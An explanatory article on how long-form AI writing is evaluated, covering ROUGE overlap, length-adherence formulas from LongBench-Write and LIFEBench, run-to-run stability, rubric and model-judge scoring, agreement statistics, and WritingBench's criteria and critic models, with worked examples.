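# Evaluating long-form writing by AI: length, analytical depth and factual accuracy

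## What a test of long-form writing scores

In research on language models, long-form writing means output of many hundreds or thousands of words, such as essays, stories, surveys of scientific literature and business reports. Developers test models on it to compare them, and some also train models on the resulting scores. The subject widened when companies such as OpenAI and Google released deep research agents, AI systems that search the web in many steps and write a cited report. An essay can succeed by being readable and the right length, but a research report must also be accurate and draw reasoned conclusions from what the agent found.

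Human markers are slow. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to choose the better of two paragraph-length answers, and each choice took 15 to 30 minutes. Research reports are often several thousand words long, so most tests score them automatically.

A test of long-form writing consists of a set of tasks, the outputs a model produces for them, and a scoring rule that turns each output into a number or a preference. For example, *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned the topics of 99 Chinese financial reports into requests and ran ten models on each one. One run failed, and the paper scored the other 989 generated reports against lists of the analyses that professional analysts usually carry out. A headline score depends on the tasks, the outputs and the scoring rule, so the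 same model can do well on one test and badly on another without any change in its writing.

### Overlap with a reference answer

Early tests used a scoring method from machine translation and summarisation. A person writes a reference answer, and a program counts how many words the model's output shares with it. The best-known measure for long answers is ROUGE, which *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) defines as the overlap of n-grams (runs of n words). ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

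Suppose the reference is "the tax cut raised demand". The output "the tax cut lowered demand" means the opposite, but it scores 0.8 on ROUGE-1 because four of its five words match the reference. The output "lower taxes made people spend more" is a fair paraphrase, but it scores zero because none of its words match.

Scoring a text by its word overlap with a reference does limited harm in translation, because good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other. Good open-ended writing varies much more. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) gives the example of a blog post titled "Recipes for success this Holiday season", which could reasonably explain how to roast a turkey or how to cope with the stress of holiday travel. Two good posts with that title might share almost no vocabulary.

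Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed that the method can rank answers wrongly, using questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Repeating the question five times, without answering it, scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L, ahead of two real question-answering systems at 16.1 and 18.5. The longest human answer to each question, scored against the other human answers, reached 21.2. Their own system, the best available, reached 24.4, only about four points above the repeated question. When people compared that system's answers with the human ones, 68% of the judgments favoured the human answer and 14% the system's, the reverse of the ROUGE-L ranking.

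Xu and colleagues later compared ROUGE with their experts' choices and found that it gave the expert's preferred answer the higher score in 58% of pairs. Always choosing the longer answer matched the expert's preference in 68% of pairs, and experts agreed with one another on about 80%. The models tested date from 2021 and 2022, but better models do not fix the problem because it lies in the metric.

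*FinResearchBench II* (2026), a test of financial reports, describes a general move from overlap scores to fine-grained criteria. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026), on a system that writes surveys of research literature, still reports the overlap scores ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 alongside a model's marks for critical analysis and synthesis. Its reason is that model-based marking is sensitive to the wording of the instructions and hard to reproduce. Overlap scores are reproducible, whether or not they measure quality well.

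### Four scoring rules

The simplest scoring rule now in use is a word count. A program measures length adherence, which is how close the output's length is to the length the instruction asked for. Length adherence makes up half of the score on LongBench-Write, a test introduced in *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Counting words is exact and takes little compute, but it doesn't assess the content.

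A model judge is a language model that receives a text and instructions for marking it, and returns a score or a preference. It can assess tone, order and argument, which a word count cannot. The instructions may ask for a single overall mark or for marks on several criteria, such as whether the text compares two policies. In *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a model draws up five criteria for each writing request, and a judge scores the text on each from 1 to 10. Model judges also have faults, including length bias, a tendency to prefer longer texts whatever their content. Bai and colleagues told their judge to disregard length when marking quality, so that the quality mark would stay separate from the length score.

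A rubric is a set of criteria for one task, often with weights. People or a model write it before judging starts, and the judge then assesses each criterion separately, usually as met or unmet. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests, with weights from −5 to +5. A negative weight takes points away, for instance for a false statement or a digression. Weights of 4 or 5 in either direction are for what a report must do or must avoid, and smaller ones are for what is desirable or unwelcome.

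Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recommending one option and 3 for mentioning running costs, and deducts 4 for relying on a withdrawn study. A report that makes a recommendation, omits the costs and relies on the withdrawn study earns 5 − 4 = 1 point out of a possible 8. A reader can see where the report gained and lost points, which is hard to tell from a single score such as 6 out of 10. But rubrics take a lot of work to write, and the requests and rubrics of Sharma and colleagues took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request.

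Under the last rule, a model splits the report into claims, which are single checkable statements, and looks for evidence on each. A long report may contain hundreds. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026), an analysis of how AI-generated interpretations earn acceptance, describes two tools that do this. SAFE checks claims one by one through search, and VeriScore scores only verifiable claims. The result is usually factual precision, the share of a text's claims that evidence supports. A text can score high on precision by saying little or by stating only what everyone knows. Factual recall is the share of the facts a text should contain that it states correctly, so someone has to decide which facts those are.

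Claims in a research report also carry citations, which need a separate check. Citation support means that the cited page backs the claim. If a newspaper misprints the date of a law and a report repeats the date with a link to the article, the citation supports the claim even though the claim is false. A true claim can also have a link to a page that never mentions it.

### One text at a time, or two

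A judge can score writing in two main ways, and the choice affects the result. In pointwise scoring it marks one text alone, and in pairwise scoring it chooses the better of two texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds listwise ranking, in which the judge puts several texts in order. Pointwise marks are easy to convert into preferences, since the text with the higher mark is preferred.

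Pairwise scoring takes more work than pointwise scoring. Scoring ten reports pointwise takes ten judgements. The same reports form 45 pairs, and a careful tester shows each pair in both orders in case the judge favours whichever text comes first, which makes 90 judgements of two reports each.

Judging replies side by side can distinguish them better than scoring each one alone. *PersEvalBench* (2026) covers 403 pairs of replies in which one reply used a person's history appropriately and the other did not. When judges scored each reply alone from 1 to 5, the good reply scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the bad reply scored higher in about 1%. Breaking those ties at random would have raised the accuracy of separate scoring to roughly 81%. When judges saw both replies together, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time.

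By contrast, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that pointwise scoring tended to work better than pairwise scoring, and cost less, for rating texts on qualities such as grandstanding. Its pointwise scores were averages of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Such averages come out as fractions and seldom tie, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Neither study used long reports, so which method works better for them still has to be tested.

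### Agreement and rank correlation

Researchers check a scoring rule by comparing its results with other judgments, ideally those of human experts. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match. If an expert and a judge each choose the better essay in four pairs and agree on three, the agreement rate is 75%. Tossing a coin would give 50% on average, so 75% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

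Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It equals the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. In the essay example, κ is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

Wang and colleagues use model judges to score reports against a rubric of yes-or-no checkpoints. The first author, a finance graduate student, marked 300 of these decisions without seeing the judges' answers and matched one judge on 74.3% of them (κ = 0.49). Two model judges, compared with each other over the available reports, reached a κ of 0.71. The judges agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with the first author, so high agreement between models is evidence of consistency but only weak evidence of accuracy.

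Rank correlation compares whole orderings. Suppose an expert ranks four reports P, Q, R, S from best to worst, and a judge ranks them P, R, Q, S. They order five of the six pairs the same way and disagree only on Q and R. Kendall's τ is the number of matching pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the total, or (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's ρ uses the squared difference between each report's two ranks. Q and R each differ by one place, so the squares add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Both measures range from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and are about 0 for unrelated orders. The agreement rate, the share of pairs ordered the same way, is 83%. Because these statistics can differ for the same rankings, figures from different studies are comparable only when they use the same statistic.

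Wang and colleagues found that their two judges' rankings of the ten research agents had a τ of 0.87. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so, barring ties, the judges ordered about three pairs differently. The researchers then kept the judge's decisions but counted only the requirements that appeared in the single expert report behind each task. The new ranking had a τ of 0.60 with the ranking based on all the requirements, so nine of the 45 pairs changed order. In that study, changing what was scored affected the rankings more than changing the judge did.

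### What a research report has to do

An essay of set length should follow the instructions on length, style and format, read well and stay on topic. A research report must also tell readers things they didn't know, so a test of reports has to score coverage, use of evidence, analysis and factual accuracy, which an essay test can leave out.

Analytical depth is how well a report reasons from its evidence about causes, comparisons, conflicts and implications, beyond listing facts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a report on an oil and gas producer, which may list production, reserves and costs correctly without comparing the company with its competitors or explaining whether its advantage can last.

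Coverage is the share of the content expected in a good report that a report includes. Some of that content is not mentioned in the request. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone asking for an explanation of a medical treatment. A well-informed reader would expect it to cover side effects or costs, even though the question did not mention them. Judging coverage takes knowledge of the field. Xu and colleagues compared 50 explanations their experts gave for their choices with 50 given by non-specialist markers in an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 for the non-specialists, and gave completeness as a deciding reason 12 times, compared with 6.

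There is also no single correct report to compare against. As Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *DREAM*, a framework for marking the output of deep research agents, two experts will write different reports of potentially equal quality on the same question. Some tests still have the judge compare the report under test with a reference report on the same task. Because the judge compares substance, this method avoids the crude failures of ROUGE, but it can still penalise a sound report that approached the question differently.

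*DREAM* also offers a convenient map. Ben Avraham and colleagues extracted the criteria from existing tests, grouped them by meaning, and arrived at four headings:

- **Presentation quality** is clarity, sentence fluency and organisation, apart from whether the content is right.
- **Task compliance** covers explicit instructions, such as format and scope, and also coverage.
- **Analytical depth** takes in logical reasoning, causal explanation and critical evaluation of the evidence.
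- **Source quality** joins two separate matters, whether the cited pages support the claims and whether the claims are true.

The four scoring rules differ in how many of the four headings they cover. A word count measures only one part of task compliance, and claim checking falls almost entirely under source quality. A model judge or a rubric can in principle cover all four, but a judge without access to outside evidence can rely only on its training to decide whether claims are true.

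### Three invented reports

Three invented reports make the differences easier to follow. Each answers the same request for a research report of 3,000 words.

| Invented report | Words | Claims | True claims | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 40 | 40 | Fluent generalities |
| B | 1,800 | 60 | 57 | Explains why the sources conflict |
| C | 6,000 | 200 | 180 | Little |

Report A is exactly the requested length and contains no errors, largely because it makes so few claims. Report B is much shorter than requested and gets three claims wrong, but it explains why the sources disagree. Report C is twice the requested length and makes more true claims than A and B combined, but also far more false ones. B and C each make one claim per 30 words, while A makes one per 75.

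## Tests that count words

Length is the easiest thing to check about reports A, B and C, which were each supposed to be 3,000 words. LongBench-Write, a test Bai and colleagues built in 2024, bases half of a model's score on how closely its texts match the requested length. Its 120 prompts, 60 in Chinese and 60 in English, all state a required length, with an average of 2,772 words and a median of 1,550. Of these, 27 ask for 4,000 words or more. Creative writing is the largest group, with 31 prompts, followed by academic writing with 22. The rest include news reports, forum posts and teaching materials. The program counts characters in Chinese texts because written Chinese has no spaces between words.

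### The length formula

Call the required length R and the length of the model's text W.

- If the text is too long, the length score is 100 × (1 − (W/R − 1) / 3).
- If the text is too short, the length score is 100 × (1 − (R/W − 1) / 2).

A text of exactly the required length scores 100. The score falls to zero for texts that are four times the required length or more, or a third of it or less. Bai and colleagues made the penalty for short texts steeper because they think short texts are often the worse problem. A text of twice the required length scores 66.7, while a text of half the required length scores 50.

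Report A has exactly 3,000 words and scores 100. Report B has 1,800 words, which is 1,200 too few, so R/W is 1.667 and the score is 100 × (1 − 0.667/2) = 66.7. Report C has 6,000 words, which is 3,000 too many, so W/R is 2 and the score is 100 × (1 − 1/3), which is also 66.7.

The final LongBench-Write score is the average of the length score and a quality mark from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o rates each text from 1 to 5 on six dimensions: relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. It receives only the request and the text, so it has no outside evidence for rating accuracy. The quality mark is the average of the six ratings, converted to a scale of 100.

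Even if the judge gave report B full marks for quality, B's final score would be (66.7 + 100) / 2 = 83.3. Report A would score higher with any quality mark above 66.7, and eleven of the twelve models in the original results averaged more than that. A is fluent and free of errors, so it would probably get such a mark and outscore B, despite B's better analysis.

That outcome depends on the choice of equal weighting. Suppose length counted for a fifth of the score and the judge gave B a quality mark of 95. B would then score 89.3, and A would need a quality mark above 86.7 to win.

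### The 2,000-word ceiling of 2024

Bai and colleagues built LongBench-Write because the models of 2024 could not write at length. They first measured the problem with LongWrite-Ruler, a smaller test of eight instructions, four in each language. One is "Write a L-word article on the history of the Roman Empire". The researchers replaced L with each of six lengths from 1,000 to 30,000, making 48 prompts, and recorded how many words each of eight models wrote. None wrote more than about 2,000. When the prompts asked for more than 10,000 words, the average output shrank because the models refused more often.

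LongBench-Write showed the same ceiling. On tasks of 4,000 words or more, which required 8,000 on average, GPT-4o wrote an average of 1,549 words and scored 5.6 for length and 85.3 for quality. The judge was told to ignore length, so a good essay could earn a high quality score even if it was far too short. GPT-4o's interface capped its output at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,000 English words. This cap doesn't explain the result, since the researchers checked that none of the models tested on LongWrite-Ruler had reached its output limit.

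Bai and colleagues suspected that training data limits how long a model's outputs can be. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on example requests paired with good answers, and few of those answers are long. To test this, they made three training sets from about 180,000 examples, leaving out answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. They trained the same base model, GLM-4-9B, on each set, and the resulting models' longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words.

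Only the training set differed between the three models, so this is good evidence that the training examples set the length limit, at least for this model. Only about one example in a thousand was longer than 2,000 words, which is consistent with the limit the researchers had seen elsewhere.

The remedy was to add long examples, but no model could write them in one go. Bai and colleagues therefore built AgentWrite, which splits the job into steps:

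1. The model drafts a plan that gives each paragraph a main point and a word count between 200 and 1,000.
2. The model writes the paragraphs one at a time, seeing the plan and everything written so far.
3. A program joins the paragraphs together.

With AgentWrite, GPT-4o's longest outputs grew from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. On tasks of 4,000 words or more, its length score rose from 5.6 to 86.8 and its quality score from 85.3 to 87.5. Across the whole test, its score for breadth and depth rose by five points, but clarity fell by about four and coherence by about two. The researchers noticed that the model sometimes repeated earlier paragraphs or kept stopping to summarise. When it wrote the paragraphs in parallel, without seeing the others, coherence fell by almost seven points.

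Bai and colleagues then used AgentWrite to produce 6,000 long examples and added them to the training data. The longest outputs of the retrained GLM-4-9B reached between 10,000 and 20,000 words. On tasks of 4,000 words or more, the model scored 80.3 for length when trained with the 6,000 examples and zero when trained without them.

A follow-up, *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), showed that most of those examples were unnecessary. Of the 6,000 requests, 70.9% did not state a length, so they could not teach the model to hit a target. Chen and colleagues removed these, along with examples whose answers missed the stated length by a wide margin, which left 666. A chat model fine-tuned on the 666 and some general examples scored 79.9 on LongBench-Write, with under 4% as much training data as the version trained on the full set, which scored 80.5.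 They had filtered the answers with LongBench-Write's own length formula, however, so the training examples already did well on half of the test.

Another way to get longer texts is to force a model to continue. Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, tried this by changing the settings that control how a model picks its next word. Human markers found that quality fell sharply once the texts passed 2,000 words. The researchers had more success training a model on expanded versions of its own answers, which roughly doubled its output with each round. Alibaba used this method in its Qwen2.5 models, raising their output from 1,000 words to 8,000.

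### A stricter scale

LongBench-Write has few prompts at any one length, and all of them state a single target. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests length more fully, using 360 tasks in question answering, summarisation, reasoning and creative writing. Each task is set at ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, and the prompt asks for exactly, at most or at least that many words. That makes 10,800 prompts, half of them in Chinese.

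LIFEBench uses a different formula, based on the deviation d, which is the actual length minus the required length, divided by the required length. For an "exactly" instruction, a text that is too short scores 100 × e^(5d), and one that is too long scores 100 × e^(−2d). Report B is 40% short, so d is −0.4 and B scores 100 × e^(−2) = 13.5. Report C is 100% over, so d is 1 and C ties with B again, at 13.5 instead of 66.7.

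LIFEBench also penalizes small misses more heavily than LongBench-Write. A report of 2,700 words against a target of 3,000 scores 94.4 on LongBench-Write and 60.7 on LIFEBench, so a length score means little without its formula. Of the 26 models in the LIFEBench study, 23 scored below 60 on "exactly" instructions, but a text only a little more than 10% short of its target scores below 60. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75.4 with an average deviation of 13%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.3 with an average deviation of 27%.

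Most of the models did much better on "at most" instructions, since a short answer always satisfies a maximum, and 19 of them scored above 90. Long targets were the hardest. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored above 40, which is the score for a text about 18% shorter than its target. At 8,192 words, more than a tenth of the outputs on average came from what the researchers call lazy strategies, such as stopping early or refusing the task. Length adherence also depended on the input, and 19 of the 26 models did worst on summarisation, which starts from a long document.

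Part of the trouble is that the models' counts of their own words were unreliable. Zhang and colleagues told each model to end its text with a word count. On long tasks, the models tended to write too few words and overstate the count. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the requested number whether or not it had written that many words. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could draft a text, count its words and revise it, but this helped only with short texts.

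*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) describes the same weakness in three small models, whose estimates of their own length got worse as their texts grew. Of the two Qwen3 models tested, the one that estimated its length better was also better at meeting a target length.

### Running the same prompt again

Most length tests run each prompt only once, so they would miss that a model might write 3,000 words the first time and 9,000 the second. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOLTBench, which runs every prompt five times. The tasks include stories, diaries, customer-service dialogues and code libraries, in English and Chinese, with between 5 and 500 sections. The longest call for about 100,000 words.

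VOLTBench reports three length measures:

- **Length standard deviation** is the spread of the five lengths, in words.
- **Length variation coefficient** is that spread divided by the average length, so that short and long tasks are comparable.
- **Mean length accuracy** is 100 minus the percentage by which the average length misses the target, with a floor of zero.

Suppose five runs of a 20,000-word task produce 10,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 30,000 words. The average is 20,000, so mean length accuracy is a perfect 100, although only one run was the right length. The standard deviation of 8,944 words and variation coefficient of 45% reflect the differences between runs.

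The opposite case is what He and colleagues call "pseudo-stability". They ran one model ten times on another test, HelloBench, with a target of 16,000 words. The model stopped at about 900 words each time, so the lengths barely varied. A low variation coefficient is good only if mean length accuracy is high.

When asked for a story of 100 sections and 20,000 words, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1,854 words, a mean length accuracy of 9.3%, with a coefficient of variation of only 2.2%. LongWriter-8B, one of the models Bai and colleagues had trained to write at length, averaged 6,320 words, an accuracy of 31.6%, with a coefficient of variation of 45.4%. It wrote more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3, but the length of any one run was much less predictable.

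The models also failed in ways that a total word count would not show. Some wrote the first few sections and then jumped to the last one. On tasks with more than 50 sections, every model failed to finish as instructed. But most of the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

### Newer models

Maximum output length has risen a long way since 2024. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) includes an experiment in which OpenAI's models had to write 200,000-token texts in 20 parts. GPT-4o mini averaged about 28,000 characters per essay and GPT-5 about 313,000. The target was roughly 800,000 characters of English, so even GPT-5 fell well short, though its essays were as long as a short novel.

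Models can write long texts more easily than they can hit a requested length. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had five models write stories for 10,272 prompts, each asking for "approximately" a given number of words. The average target was 6,242 words and the median was 5,000. All five models had output limits far above these lengths, so the limits do not explain the missed targets.

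| Model | Average length (words) | Average error | Stories within 10% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,817 | 16.6% | 38.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3,274 | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,155 | 36.9% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,946 | 39.9% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6,651 | 40.2% | 9.6% |

GPT-5.4 had the largest average error of the five models. Its average length was only about 400 words above the average target because stories that were too long offset those that were too short. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the most accurate, but it still missed the target by more than 10% in about three out of five stories.

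Recent models often exceed a maximum length, although a maximum should be easier to respect than a target. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave models a packet of documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief of at most 3,000 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the researchers cut off any excess before marking. Many briefs still ran past the limit, although 285 never reached it. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the longest briefs of the twenty models tested and came fourteenth on score.

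Very short counts are not reliable either. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tests whether models write an exact number of words when the request is phrased in different ways. In one set of its tests, Claude Opus 4.8 complied between 36% and 83% of the time, depending on the phrasing, and GPT-5.5 between 42% and 58%. A model's score on a test that uses a single phrasing therefore depends partly on that phrasing.

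### Uses and limits of counting

Bai and colleagues found that over 1% of prompts in WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, explicitly asked for more than 2,000 words. Counting words also takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, unlike scoring with a model judge.

Because a program can check length exactly, developers can train on it directly. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) rewarded four small open models for coming close to the requested length and also trained them to count the words in their own outputs. Scores on three length tests, including LIFEBench and LongBench-Write, rose by about 21 points on average, while general ability fell by about 1.5 points. The targets were all under 4,000 words, so the method may not work for longer reports.

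Length control also makes other comparisons fairer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored the models' briefs against lists of points that an expert planner would make. The rank correlation between a model's brief length and its score was 0.26 with the 3,000-word limit and 0.70 without it, because a longer brief has room for more of the points. If one model writes three times as much as another, a tester can't easily tell whether a higher score comes from greater knowledge or just greater length.

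When a test averages length and quality into one score, a good length score can hide weaker writing. On LongBench-Write, the best of the models Bai and colleagues trained scored 84.0 overall, against 78.6 for GPT-4o. The trained model scored higher on length (82.6 against 65.3) but lower on quality (85.4 against 91.8). When the researchers compared the two models' outputs by hand, they found a tie, despite the trained model's higher overall score.

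A model can also reach the right length without planning for it. He and colleagues changed how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, picked its words. Their program blocked the model from ending its text before the last section, and pushed it to start the next section once the current one was long enough. The average output on the 20,000-word task rose to 15,651 words. The adapted model scored 85.3 overall on LongBench-Write, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far stronger model, had scored in the original tests. The judge's quality mark on the longest tasks was 86.8, so the added text was not obviously padding. But when Quan and colleagues used cruder methods to force models to keep writing, human markers found that quality collapsed, a difference that length scores alone could not have shown.

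Many requests for long texts don't state a length. Chen and colleagues inspected 6,000 requests chosen because they called for more than 2,000 words, but seven in ten gave no word count. Someone who asks for a report on a new tax without giving a length might be best served by 1,800 words or by 6,000. A formula that needs a required length can't score such a report, so a person or a model judge has to read it and decide whether its length suits the question.

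## Model judges scoring general writing

WritingBench uses a model to write five criteria for each request, and it can score a text whether or not the request stated a length. Wu and colleagues released it in March 2025 with 1,239 requests in six domains: academic and engineering writing, finance and business, politics and law, literature and art, education, and advertising and marketing. The domains contain 100 subdomains, from patents and white papers to lesson plans and song lyrics.

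### Building the requests

ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the requests, ten at a time for a given subdomain. A model then rewrote the drafts using six possible changes: set a length, prescribe a format, set a style, add details about the user, ask for particular content, or shorten the wording. It also listed any background documents the task needed, such as financial reports for a market analysis.

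Thirty annotators who had passed tests of specialist knowledge found these documents and extracted the relevant passages. Five experts then revised unclear or unrealistic requests and removed unnecessary material. The requests average 1,546 tokens with their documents, compared with 87 on LongBench-Write. Because the documents are supplied, a judge can check an answer against them.

In April 2025 Wu and colleagues switched to a revised set of 1,000 requests, which the published version of their paper uses. They changed the judge at the same time, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

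### From a request to a score

In one request, a researcher who studies energy saving in buildings asks for a detailed outline of a paper for the journal *Building and Environment*. The researcher has six months of air-conditioning data from an office building, including records of a control system that uses deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error.

Each of the five criteria for this request has a name, a description, and an explanation of what earns a score of 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 or 9–10. Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, reproduces one of the criteria, "Methodological Rigor". An outline with no meaningful discussion of methods earns 1 or 2. An outline with standard methods sections, but little detail on how the researcher designed, trained and validated the control system, earns 5 or 6. To earn a 9 or 10, an outline must also cover comparisons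 with other systems and a statistical analysis suited to building energy use.

The judge scores the outline on each criterion separately, giving a whole number and a reason that refers to the text. If the outline gets 6 for methodological rigor and 7, 7, 8 and 9 on the other four criteria, its overall score is the average, 37 / 5 = 7.4.

The five criteria count equally, so the model's choice of criteria determines which qualities affect the score and by how much. Suppose the criteria for the invented reports A and B from earlier are analysis, use of sources, organisation, tone and length. Report B might earn 9, 9, 8, 8 and 4, an average of 7.6, and report A might earn 4, 5, 8, 8 and 10, an average of 7.0. B would win, although A would probably win on LongBench-Write. If the model had written a criterion on grammar instead of analysis, and A earned 9 for it and B earned 8, A would win by 8.0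 to 7.4. For the published version, Wu and colleagues had people check that the criteria were reasonable.

Testing one model on 1,000 requests takes 5,000 judgments, because each answer gets five marks. To reduce the computing needed, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a critic, a small judge with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained the first critic on 50,000 examples and the second on about 155,000 marks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given to answers from about 40 models.

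The second critic's training examples used WritingBench's requests and criteria, and some of the answers came from the models it would later mark. This probably helps the critic reproduce Claude's marks on WritingBench, so its agreement with Claude there is weak evidence that it would mark other requests well. The critic's public download page (AQuarterMile, *WritingBench-Critic-Model-Qwen-7B*) still lists 50,000 training examples, so it is unclear whether testers who download the critic get the first version or the second.

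### Higher marks for format than for content

Some of the criteria concern the style, format or length that a request specifies. For requests with such a requirement, Wu and colleagues compared a model's average score on all five criteria with its average on only the criteria about that requirement. The table gives the March 2025 results for three models.

| Model | Style requests: all criteria / style only | Format requests: all criteria / format only | Length requests: all criteria / length only |
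|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.7 / 8.9 | 8.6 / 9.0 | 8.6 / 8.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 8.3 / 8.7 | 8.2 / 8.9 | 8.2 / 8.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.5 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 8.6 | 7.4 / 7.5 |

The gap is widest for format. The overall averages include the format criteria, so the models did even worse on the other criteria. If one criterion in five concerned format, Qwen-2.5-7B would have averaged (5 × 7.6 − 8.6) / 4 = 7.35 on the other four.

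Wu and colleagues point out that the remaining criteria tend to emphasise content, such as use of source material and depth of writing, and conclude that models most need to improve on content. But a model wrote separate mark descriptions for each criterion, so a 9 for format and an 8 for depth are not on the same scale. A format criterion may simply be easier to satisfy in full.

Comparisons between models avoid this problem. On the same requests, DeepSeek-R1 beat Qwen-2.5-7B by 0.4 on the format criteria and by 1.0 on all the criteria, so the content criteria separated the two models more than the format criteria did. Models scored relatively poorly on novel continuations, tender proposals and white papers, which need long texts and specialist knowledge.

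The pattern for style and format held in the published version, where GPT-4o scored 8.0 on style criteria against 6.9 on all criteria, and 7.5 on format criteria against 7.0. The pattern for length did not hold, as only five of the 17 models scored higher on length criteria than on all criteria. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower (7.5 against 7.7).

### Length without a word count

In WritingBench, a model scores length by reading the text, as it does tone and depth, and no program counts the words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is less precise for complex requirements, such as a separate word count for each section, and suggest combining the judge with rule-based checks.

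One example is a request for four advertising lines for a pet grooming salon. Gemini 1.5 Pro's main slogan was "Pamper Your Pet, Delight Your Heart."

| Line | Words requested | Words written |
|---|---|---|
| Main slogan | 10–15 | 6 |
| Sub-slogan | 15–20 | 14 |
| Service tagline | 8–12 | 6 |
| Brand promise | 10–15 | 6 |

All four lines are too short, and a simple script would catch every one. A judge that looks for warm and memorable wording could easily miss the sub-slogan, which is one word short.

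It is also unclear how much of a long answer the critic reads. According to the March 2025 paper, the critic's input is capped at 2,048 tokens, which would cut off the end of many answers. If applied literally, the cap would have made the test unworkable, because the critic's instructions place the request before the answer and 171 of the 1,239 requests are longer than 3,000 tokens. The critic would never have reached the answers to those requests.

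Later documents suggest that the 2,048-token limit applies to the critic's output, so the critic probably reads long answers in full. In the published version, Wu and colleagues describe the 2,048 tokens as an output limit, which would cover the critic's mark and its reasons. Their code notes list a maximum length of 2,048 for scoring beside one of 16,000 for writing answers. The second is certainly an output limit, so the first probably is too.

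### Criteria fixed by task type

HelloBench, a long-text test from 2024, uses the same checklist for every request of the same type, whatever else the request specifies. It has 647 requests in five main categories and 38 subcategories. Many of the requests state a length, but Wu and colleagues classify HelloBench as lacking requirements on style and format.

Fixed checklists are practical because researchers can check and correct each list once, and every answer to a given type of task is held to the same standard. *R2-Write* (2026), a paper on training models to revise their writing, describes HelloBench's scoring method as quicker than older approaches and closely correlated with human judgments.

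However, a fixed list cannot include criteria specific to one request, such as whether a brand promise has 10 to 15 words or whether a market analysis uses the accounts supplied with the request. Wu and colleagues found that their judges agreed with people more often when using criteria written for each request than with either of two fixed sets.

The choice of test can also change how two models compare. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge several small models on WritingBench and HelloBench. LongWriter-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were almost level on WritingBench, at 37.1 and 37.3 out of 100, but LongWriter-8B led by 37.4 to 31.8 on heuristic text generation, one part of HelloBench.

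### Training a small model on selected answers

Wu and colleagues also used their critic to choose training data. They reasoned that if the critic can recognise good writing, a model trained on the answers it scores highly should write better. They started with 24,000 examples, kept the half that the critic scored higher, and fine-tuned two small models on either the full set or the selected half. The March 2025 paper reports each model's score from the critic on WritingBench, out of 10, and its quality score on LongBench-Write, out of 5.

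| Model | WritingBench | LongBench-Write quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before training | 7.43 | 4.39 |
| Trained on all 24,000 | 8.46 | 4.69 |
| Trained on the critic's 12,000 | 8.49 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 6.35 | 3.12 |
| Trained on all 24,000 | 8.45 | 4.65 |
| Trained on the critic's 12,000 | 8.49 | 4.65 |

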